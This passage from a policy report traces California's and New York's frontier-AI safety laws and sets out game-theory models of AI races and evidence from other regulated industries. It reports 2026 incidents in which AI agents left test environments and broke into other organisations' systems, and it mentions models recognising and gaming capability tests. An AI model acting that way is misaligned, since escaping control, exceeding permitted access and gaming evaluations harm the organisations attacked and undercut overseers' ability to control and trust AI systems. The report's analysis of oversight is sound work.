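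OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticised SB 1047. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that critics called the bill a threat to innovation and said some of its requirements were technically infeasible. But Elon Musk supported the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom to criticise OpenAI's opposition to it.

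In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied "stringent standards" to even basic uses of a large system. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was going.

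Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047's stringent standards explains his decisions better than his objection that it covered only the largest models. A year after vetoing it, he signed SB 53, which requires far less of the companies it covers. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it does even less about small models. This suggests that the burden on large developers mattered more to the outcome than the choice of which models to regulate.

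After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

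The group also thought disclosure was not enough by itself, because developers can reveal only what they know. Outside evaluators could bring more people and a wider range of expertise to the search for risks, and would have less commercial interest in the result. Commenters on the group's draft had warned that qualified evaluators were few, had no agreed standards for their work and had too little access to the models. Jackson gives the example of METR, which had only limited access to information about OpenAI's o3 model when evaluating it. She also notes that the working group's report does not mention a kill switch, the popular name for the shutdown capability in SB 1047.

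### From July to September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May 2025. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents only in July, so the unanimous vote does not show that senators supported them. Encode AI (2025), which sponsored the bill with Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, announced these additions on 9 July and described them as the working group's recommendations written into legislation.

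The sponsors presented the new bill as modest. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a sensible argument to make to hesitant legislators, but if it was accurate, the law would at first change little in the companies that already kept their promises.

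The Assembly committee then made the bill stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener agreed in July to require annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough for anyone to tell. The second check would have addressed the main weakness of SB 53, which is that it rewards vague promises. The amendments also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but did not require them to have that ability. Developers also had to report an incident when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds.

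Seven weeks later, much of this had been removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists cuts made "to address opposition concerns" in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September. Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed the audits and the protection for contractors who report dangers. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of making public their assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, developers now send the state confidential summaries. The final list of topics for a safety framework no longer includes the ability to shut a model down.

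The amendments also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In July, the theft of a model's weights was reportable in itself, as was a loss of control that damaged property. From September, both were reportable only if someone was killed or injured, unless the event fell into another category. This change is why California and Europe differ in the earlier example of stolen weights. Deception by a model was also reportable only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

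A few changes made the rules stricter. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish its safety plan, and the September text also required the developer to comply with it. The September text also gave basic duties to developers below the revenue threshold, which would have had none under the July amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Panel's recommendations, November 2026 |
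|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Developer hires an auditor | Annual audit from 2030 | None required | Independent testing during training, development and release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the model | Developer discloses whether it can | No specific duty | Developer must show that it can; the state may order it |
| Decision to release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer explains its decision | Developer summarises its risk assessments | State sets baseline safety standards |
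| Deadline for critical incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 48 hours |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Protected, along with former employees |

The legislature had little time to discuss the September changes in public. At the committee's only hearing on them, the chair gave two witnesses on each side two minutes each, according to a transcript from the non-profit newsroom CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The next day the Assembly passed the bill 59–7, and on 13 September the Senate agreed to the amended version 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

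SB 53 (2025) dropped the duties in SB 1047 (2024) that were most directly connected to risk. A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases could have stopped a release, and a shutdown capability could have limited the damage from a model already running. The duties that remained mostly produce information, which reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Evidence that SB 53 has had little effect would therefore not show that SB 1047 would have failed.

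### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process a few months later. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required independent audits, which was its most significant difference from SB 53 at the time. That version also set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

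Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced much of its text with wording from SB 53. They removed the ban and the audits and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the state gained its new supervisory office.

Technology companies had long complained that rules differed from state to state. Once New York modeled its law on California's, the concessions Wiener had made in Sacramento applied in both states, and New York's advocates had to argue for each stricter provision as a departure from a common standard. A uniform rule could have been strict, but California's law, which passed first, had already lost its audit requirement.

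### The dropped duties return in 2026

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. In an open letter to Newsom in August 2025, it warned that large firms could absorb the costs of state rules but young companies often could not. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the September amendments to SB 53 further weakened OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation, because the bill no longer required audits and applied mainly to the state's largest developers.

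On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter, a month after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

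Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, considers whether OpenAI may have wanted to prevent another such incident, reassure regulators and investors, or raise costs for smaller competitors. These motives are compatible, and the content of the request is more informative than the motive. OpenAI asked for duties that address the kind of failure it had just suffered and was already paying to prevent. Neither news report mentions a request for independent audits or larger penalties, so the company's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested.

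Newsom changed his own position further. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, a kill switch and reporting of more loss-of-control incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed two years before, and he was responding to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

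By then the governor had also signed the two bills on auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither requires a developer to use an auditor.

On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person panel: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. According to Random Lengths News, the panel proposed that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and release. Developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

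According to CalMatters, the panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable events. It would also allow the government to limit the use of AI to design AI, which some experts believe makes systems more dangerous. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. SB 1047 had no such provisions, so the panel did more than revive the old bill.

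The panel also tried to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check, an old problem in auditing. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, in the hope of further work. The panel recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the license of any that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. The state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and auditors would still need the developer's cooperation to see inside the model.

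None of this is law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation without endorsing particular measures. Its spokesman was Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the 2025 working group and by then the company's chief global affairs officer. As his move shows, the experts, companies and advocates in this history are not fixed groups.

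### When a change between drafts shows influence

A provision that matches a group's request is evidence of influence only if the provision would have been less likely without the request. Suppose six provisions that advocates asked for become law. If officials would have adopted five of them anyway, the advocates were responsible for only one, but counting matches would credit them with all six.

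Advocates adjust their requests to what they think can pass, so the share of requests granted is a poor measure of their influence. SB 53's sponsors got a larger share of what they asked for than SB 1047's supporters did, partly because they asked for less. The number of supporters is no better a measure. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists more than 40 organisations in favour of SB 53 and eight against it, yet changes in the final weeks brought the bill closer to what its opponents wanted.

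That change is the clearest case of influence in the California record, and the influence came from industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated the motive in an official document: several business groups had said they would oppose the bill unless it was amended. The experts' advice can't explain the loss of the audits, because the working group had favoured outside evaluation. Nor did any event in those seven weeks make audits look less useful. The record doesn't show which opponent secured which cut, or how much the governor's office asked for. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so Wiener had reason to remove anything that might provoke another veto, whether or not a company requested it.

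On 7 July 2025, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million. Nine days later, the same figure was in the amendments to SB 53, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Anthropic's proposal when explaining it. Many people might have suggested exempting small companies, but the specific figure and the citation make it easy to trace this threshold to Anthropic's proposal. They do not show that Anthropic lobbied for it, since the committee may simply have found the figure convenient.

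Safety advocates may have had less influence on SB 53's main duties than it appears. Encode and its partners wanted developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the law requires both. But the governor's working group had recommended disclosure and incident reporting three weeks before the duties entered the bill, and the sponsors described the bill as an application of the group's report. The sponsors were not clearly responsible even for the audits added to the bill in July 2025. The version that Encode celebrated on 9 July did not include them, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added them, was promoting her own bill on AI auditors.

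The advocates may have influenced SB 53 more through the earlier fight over SB 1047 than through lobbying over SB 53's own text. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his veto message committed him to the view that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he then convened the working group. Without that fight, there would probably have been no working group in that form and no report for SB 53 to follow.

The EU Council had drafted rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers were not only reacting to a famous product. The draft is equally consistent with early campaigners putting these models on the agenda and with officials noticing for themselves that a law based on uses did not account for a model with many uses. ChatGPT better explains why Parliament's 2023 text went further and received so much attention. I think advocates deserve more credit for the survival of binding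 duties that December, when France, Germany and Italy were pushing against them, but Parliament also had its own reasons to defend a text it had already adopted.

Advocates' demands for audits and a shutdown capability hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, so the demands alone cannot explain why Newsom rejected those measures in 2024 and sought them in 2026. The agent incidents can explain the reversal, perhaps together with his expected run for president. Advocacy helps to explain which measures he chose once he wanted to act, because the legislature had already passed SB 1047 and an official in a hurry could borrow from it.

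California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, which will allow a clearer test of what shapes the rules. The panel's proposals are public and specific, and the companies will have to say which ones they oppose. If legislators adopt the 48-hour deadline but drop the state's power to assign auditors after developers object to losing that choice, it will be fairly clear that the objections were the cause. If the whole package stalls as the incidents drop out of the news, that would suggest its support came mostly from the alarm of 2026.

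## What strategic models predict

A company that takes more care than its rivals spends more time and money, and may lose the market to them. If every company reasons this way, all of them may take less care than any of them would like. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this happens and whether a rule would change it. The models below are useful for working out what a rule must do to change a company's conduct, which we can then compare with the AI Act and SB 53. We can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is, because most of their numbers are assumptions.

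### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it does not, the result is a disaster.

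A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams each have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to lower its safety.

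The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further small cut equals the expected loss. Write *s* for the safety level every team has reached, *e* for enmity, *n* for the number of teams and *µ* for the maximum capability. A cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *e* and *µ* are both 1, two teams end up with a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect if both took every precaution. With five teams, safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

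Armstrong and colleagues do not include a regulator, but one is easy to add to the example. If a law held both teams to a minimum safety of 0.8, each would choose exactly 0.8. The risk of disaster would fall to 20% and each team's payoff would rise to 0.4. Both would therefore prefer the law to no law, though either would gain by breaking it unnoticed.

This result depends on the assumption that cutting safety gives a team a real advantage in a race with one winner. If capability matters more than cutting safety, the teams take more precautions. In the two-team example, doubling the maximum capability to 2 is enough to make both teams take every precaution without any law.

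The AI Act and SB 53 each bind several competitors at once, as the example requires. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counts the Act's Article 55 among the provisions that raise minimum safety practices in a coordinated way. That is fair for testing and reporting, which the Act requires of every provider of a model with systemic risk. But neither law sets a common figure like the example's 0.8, because each company proposes its own limit on risk.

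Transparency laws could also increase risk. In the model, when the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it. This effect is probably small for SB 53, because the law mostly makes companies disclose safety practices and risks, and they can already judge their rivals' capabilities from released products.

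### When a rule helps and when it gets in the way

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask whether a rule is worth having. In their model, companies need a fixed number of development rounds to win a large prize. A company can follow safety procedures, at a small cost per round, or ignore them and move faster. A company that ignores them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

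In one of their examples the prize is 10,000, and a careful company needs 100 rounds to reach it. A company that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast and needs about 67. Averaged over the rounds it takes, the prize is worth 100 per round to a careful winner and 150 to one that cuts corners. Two companies that finish together share it. Suppose cutting corners carries a 60% chance of disaster. Leaving out the much smaller costs and sales in each round, a company can expect these payoffs per round:

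| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and earn 30. A rule that made both of them careful would raise that to 50 each.

At other levels of risk, the rule would be unnecessary or harmful. If the chance of disaster were 90%, a company that cut corners against a careful rival would expect only 15, so most would be careful anyway. If it were 20%, two companies that both cut corners would expect 60 each, more than the 50 they would get by being careful. For companies that gain this much speed, Han and colleagues find that a rule helps only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. This range widens with more competitors, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners.

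The claim that rules do harm at low risk depends on who suffers the disaster. In the main model, only the company responsible bears the loss, and in an extension the damage spreads to the other companies in the race. "Social welfare" is the companies' average payoff. The AI Act and SB 53 address events such as a biological attack, in which most of the victims would be members of the public. Counting their losses would justify a rule at much lower levels of risk. Companies would also make worse choices if the public suffered most of the damage, because they would have less reason to avoid it.

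The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which the regulator has some chance each round of catching a company that cuts corners and taking away its sales for that round. This penalty hardly matters in a short race, where a round's sales are worth 4 and the prize is worth 100 per round. Even losing sales in all later rounds does not change the result. In a long race, where sales matter more than a distant prize, monitoring becomes the main influence on behaviour. A penalty therefore has to threaten whatever the company is racing for. The Commission's power to order corrective measures could do that if it kept a model off the market, but SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation could not.

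Experiments give some support to the idea that competition drives these choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a "Safe" move advances a company by 1 and an "Unsafe" move by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a company that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to lose everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race of this kind responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. A law designed for an average company may therefore fail with one that is behind. However, unlike AI companies, the players had no employees, customers or regulators to answer to.

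### Safety effort and speed

A company can obey a rule on safety and still race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats safety effort and racing separately by letting each developer divide its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

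Making every developer spend 25% on safety would lower that chance to 53.6%. A shared rule on capability research, set to give the developers the best joint result, would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only partway, and much of the benefit would be lost.

Two assumptions account for most of the difference. The first is that spending five times as much on safety makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. The second is that time helps much more than spending, with a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cutting the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down could add danger, since the world would spend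 longer with risky systems in use. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in the model each developer still gains as much from going faster. The AI Act and SB 53 don't limit speed either. The Code comes closest to a speed limit, because a signatory must hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria. This could delay a dangerous model, but a company with lenient criteria might never have to hold one back.

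Companies may sometimes slow down without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are further above it. If so, companies would most need a rule when they are already far ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe, and they would also have the least reason to accept one then.

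Gan reports that in a two-firm model of this kind, hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, but both findings can be right. In a single contest, knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. Over a longer race, a company that slows down in return for its rival's restraint needs a way to check whether the rival has slowed.

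### How a weak safety standard can backfire

In the race models, each company builds its whole product itself. In practice, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and other firms adapt it for uses such as medical advice or legal work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a safety standard applies to the developer, to a firm that adapts the model, or to both.

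Their model has two firms, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model for one use. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for each firm, which may be zero. The developer then chooses how safe to make the AI model. The specialist can make it safer still before selling the product, and the two firms share the revenue. If either firm walks away, both receive nothing.

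The simplest version, from the first draft of the paper, deals only with safety. The developer and the specialist each bear a cost equal to the square of the safety they contribute, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. Revenue equals the safety of the final product, assuming that customers pay more for a safer one. This example also assumes that the two firms split the revenue equally.

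With no rule, the specialist earns half a unit for each unit of safety it adds. It keeps adding safety until the next improvement would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the developer has done. The developer makes the same calculation and also provides 0.25. The product's safety is therefore 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

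Now the regulator requires the final product to have a safety of at least 0.49, and places this duty only on the specialist. The product already exceeds this standard, but the rule gives the developer a new option.

1. If the developer provides 0.25 as before, the specialist brings the product to 0.5 and the developer again makes 0.1875.
2. If the developer provides nothing, the specialist must raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The work costs it 0.2401 and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays, with a profit of only 0.0049.
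3. The developer then receives 0.245 without spending anything on safety. This is more than 0.1875, so it provides nothing.

The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up for missing safety, which the developer could not count on before.

Safety falls further with a weaker standard. At a minimum of 0.38, the developer makes 0.19 by doing nothing, slightly more than before, and the product's safety drops to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer does better by continuing to contribute, so the rule has no effect. Standards between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduce safety in this example.

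The same functions give the results for other rules, rounded to three decimal places:

| Minimum safety | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 on the specialist only | 0.168 | 0.8 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
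| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong standard on the specialist alone raises safety. The developer has to contribute just enough to keep the specialist in business, and takes all the profit. A standard on the developer alone also raises safety, but leaves the developer worse off than it would be with no rule.

With suitable standards on both firms, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms could not reach this result through a promise. Once the developer had provided 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25 and earn 0.313. The developer would foresee this and provide less. Laufer and colleagues call the law a commitment device because each firm can safely do its part when the law prevents the other from holding back. In this example, however, if the standard on the final product were above 2, revenue could not cover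 the cost of meeting it, and neither firm would take part.

The revised paper also lets the firms invest in the model's performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general shape, some weak standard on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. Standards that benefit both firms exist under similar but slightly narrower conditions. Letting the firms bargain over their shares of the revenue doesn't prevent backfiring. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games and found backfiring under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

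### How far this applies to current law

The harmful case requires a standard that falls mainly on the downstream firm. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and SB 53 bind the developer, and Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when only the developer is regulated. Their result is therefore closer to an argument for these laws than against them, because the Commission's first proposal in 2021 would have placed the duties mainly on firms selling particular uses of AI. The table also shows that the developer profits when the duty falls on its customers, which fits OpenAI's lobbying in 2022 against having GPT-3 treated as high-risk.

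Harmful bias may be an exception. The final Code dropped large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess, while the Act's postponed rules on high-risk uses will place duties on companies that sell hiring tools. The European scheme will therefore rely more on downstream firms to address this risk. A developer could then do less about bias in the model and leave its customers to fix what they can.

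The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither firm would provide any without a rule, so a weak standard couldn't reduce it. That may well be the case for the risks SB 53 covers. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer medical errors, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help strangers make a weapon. A weak standard therefore seems more likely to reduce everyday reliability than protection against catastrophic risk.

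Another assumption, that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, favours rules that bind only the developer. In reality, as Laufer and colleagues note, adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially if anyone can download its weights. Most businesses that adapt a model have no duties as providers under the AI Act. A strict standard on the original developer could therefore improve the final product's safety less than the table suggests.

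The regulator in the model sets a minimum that both firms must meet or leave, whereas SB 53 lets the developer set its own standard. In the example, a developer could comply by choosing 0.25, the level it would have provided anyway. The AI Office's power to challenge a framework gives the European rules at least a way to raise that number. The model also has only one developer and one specialist, so it leaves out the competition that is central to the race models.

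### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

In political debate, a "weak" law usually means one that imposes light duties, regardless of who has to meet them. Such a law might do little by itself but still matter because of what it makes possible later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this possibility from the viewpoint of someone who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe.

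The post supports weak laws mostly as preparation for stronger ones. A government must know who is developing what before it can restrict AI development, and a modest reporting law can build that capacity. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections make it more likely the public will hear about alarming behaviour in time to act. A standards body set up for a limited task could later take on a larger one. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may also find the next one more familiar.

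On the other side, campaigners have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves less of it for a strong one. This matters more if very powerful AI is close. Legislators may also decide that they have already dealt with the problem, which is called "regulation fatigue" in the post. According to the post, a duty to follow a framework may also reward vague promises.

An example with invented figures shows why the effect on later laws matters so much. Suppose a strong law would cut the risk of catastrophe by half, a weak one would cut it by 2%, and the strong law has a 20% chance of passing if no weak one does. The expected reduction without the weak law is then 10%. If passing the weak law first lowered the strong law's chance to about 17%, the loss would cancel the weak law's direct benefit, and a larger drop would leave us worse off. If it instead raised that chance by the same three or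 so percentage points, the benefit would double.

Nobody knows which way this effect goes. The post's search for evidence was inconclusive. The most rigorous study it turned up was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some went in the opposite direction. Those experiments are also a poor guide to legislatures, where companies lobby and the members change.

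The post supports weak laws but favors putting extra effort into strong ones. It treats SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as easy cases, because a group could endorse them without taking support away from any stronger bill. This is less convincing because the RAISE Act itself lost its audits and its ban on risky releases when New York rewrote it on SB 53's model.

California's experience suggests the opposite. Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 shows that he was still willing to regulate after signing SB 53. But the agent incidents happened between the signing and the order, and he might have asked for the same measures if SB 53 had never passed.

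Two replies to the post question measures that it regards as useful. The post calls limits on AI chip exports close to a "free win" because they slow development abroad and reduce the pressure to race. One commenter answers that they damage the prospects for international cooperation on AI. If so, they would also hinder the international ban that the post's author wants. Another commenter objects to laws that rely on capability tests, which the post considers overrated but still worth having. The commenter thinks regulators design these tests like compliance audits, with one test and one result, although a model may recognise the test. An assessment that compared attacks by testers, the model's behaviour in real use and repeat tests by separate teams would be harder to game. A law that requires only one test could still build a regulator's skills, but it might also make officials too confident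 in the result.

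## What regulation achieved in other hazardous industries

The AI laws use tools that are decades old. Factories, food companies and retailers have had to write risk plans, disclose failures or let inspectors in, and economists have measured the effects of some of these requirements. We can't use their studies to predict how large an effect the AI Act or SB 53 will have, but the studies help show when each tool works.

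All of these studies need an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and most get it by comparing changes in two places. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example. Colorado adopted a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft there fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no such law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's figure had also risen by 4.5, it would have reached 97, so the law's estimated effect is eight fewer reports per 100,000 people. This estimate is right only if the figures in both states would have changed by the same amount without the law.

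### Inspections

California's workplace-safety agency chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection, which made it easier to measure what inspections achieve. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so comparing these workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. Comparing them with their own past would overstate the benefit, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without a visit.

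*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones, using data from 1996 to 2006. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as the inspected one, had at least ten employees and had not been inspected in the previous two years. According to the Department of Labor's review of the same title, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26% after an inspection. Sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings and company survival showed no change.

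Together, the two figures imply that the average cost of a claim fell by about 18%. This counts against the idea that inspected companies merely discouraged workers from claiming for minor injuries, because that would have raised the average cost.

The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers did not know which workplaces the agency had drawn its random sample from, so they had to look for matches among all uninspected workplaces. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on their list, and a few of the skipped workplaces may have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

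All 818 workplaces had to obey the same safety law, so the study measures the effect of adding inspections to a law already in force. California's SB 53 provides for no routine inspections and requires no audits. The 9.5% result is therefore evidence for a measure that SB 53 lacks. The AI Office can demand documents and test models, which is closer to what the Californian inspectors did. However, each inspected firm had a single site, and an inspector may have pointed out hazards that nobody there had noticed. A large AI developer has its own safety staff and is less likely to need that kind of help.

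### Required risk plans

The closest precedent for a mandatory safety framework is a group of state laws on toxic chemicals. These laws required each facility to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used their adoption by 14 states to test their effects. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite the study as evidence that the laws reduced toxic air pollution.

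States choose whether to pass a law like this. Industry in those that do may already have been likely to become cleaner, because their voters or companies care more about pollution, and the comparison could then credit the law with part of that trend. Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in the adoption dates and design of state programmes, and found strong evidence that these programmes can affect toxic releases. An earlier version of the paper identified a problem with the data. Companies report their own releases, so closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figure, depending on whether regulators can verify it.

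Such gains may not last. A facility will probably find its cheapest improvements in the first review, and after that it can submit much the same plan every year. Coglianese and Crum accept that plans become less effective unless they are continually updated. An AI developer could similarly review its framework every year without making any substantive changes.

Coglianese and Crum's other example is a federal rule that required juice producers to identify and control the points where contamination could enter their process. A 2017 study by Minor and Parrett found less food poisoning after the rule. Juice makers use many different processes, so a single technical rule would have suited few of them. But food poisoning is common enough for researchers to see a change within a few years.

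Chemical accidents are a closer match for the AI laws' main concern, because the worst ones are rare and kill people outside the company. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes two efforts to change how chemical companies manage this risk, a section of the federal Clean Air Act and a trade-association programme called Responsible Care. Responsible Care requires managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community. It doesn't prescribe accident-prevention technology or set a level of safety, and SB 53's framework duty leaves companies similar freedom. However, the successes that Coglianese and Crum cite are in routine pollution and food poisoning, and they give no comparable result for explosions or leaks.

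### Disclosure and notification

All 50 American states adopted data-breach notification laws between 2003 and 2018. Legislators expected that the notices would let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending them.

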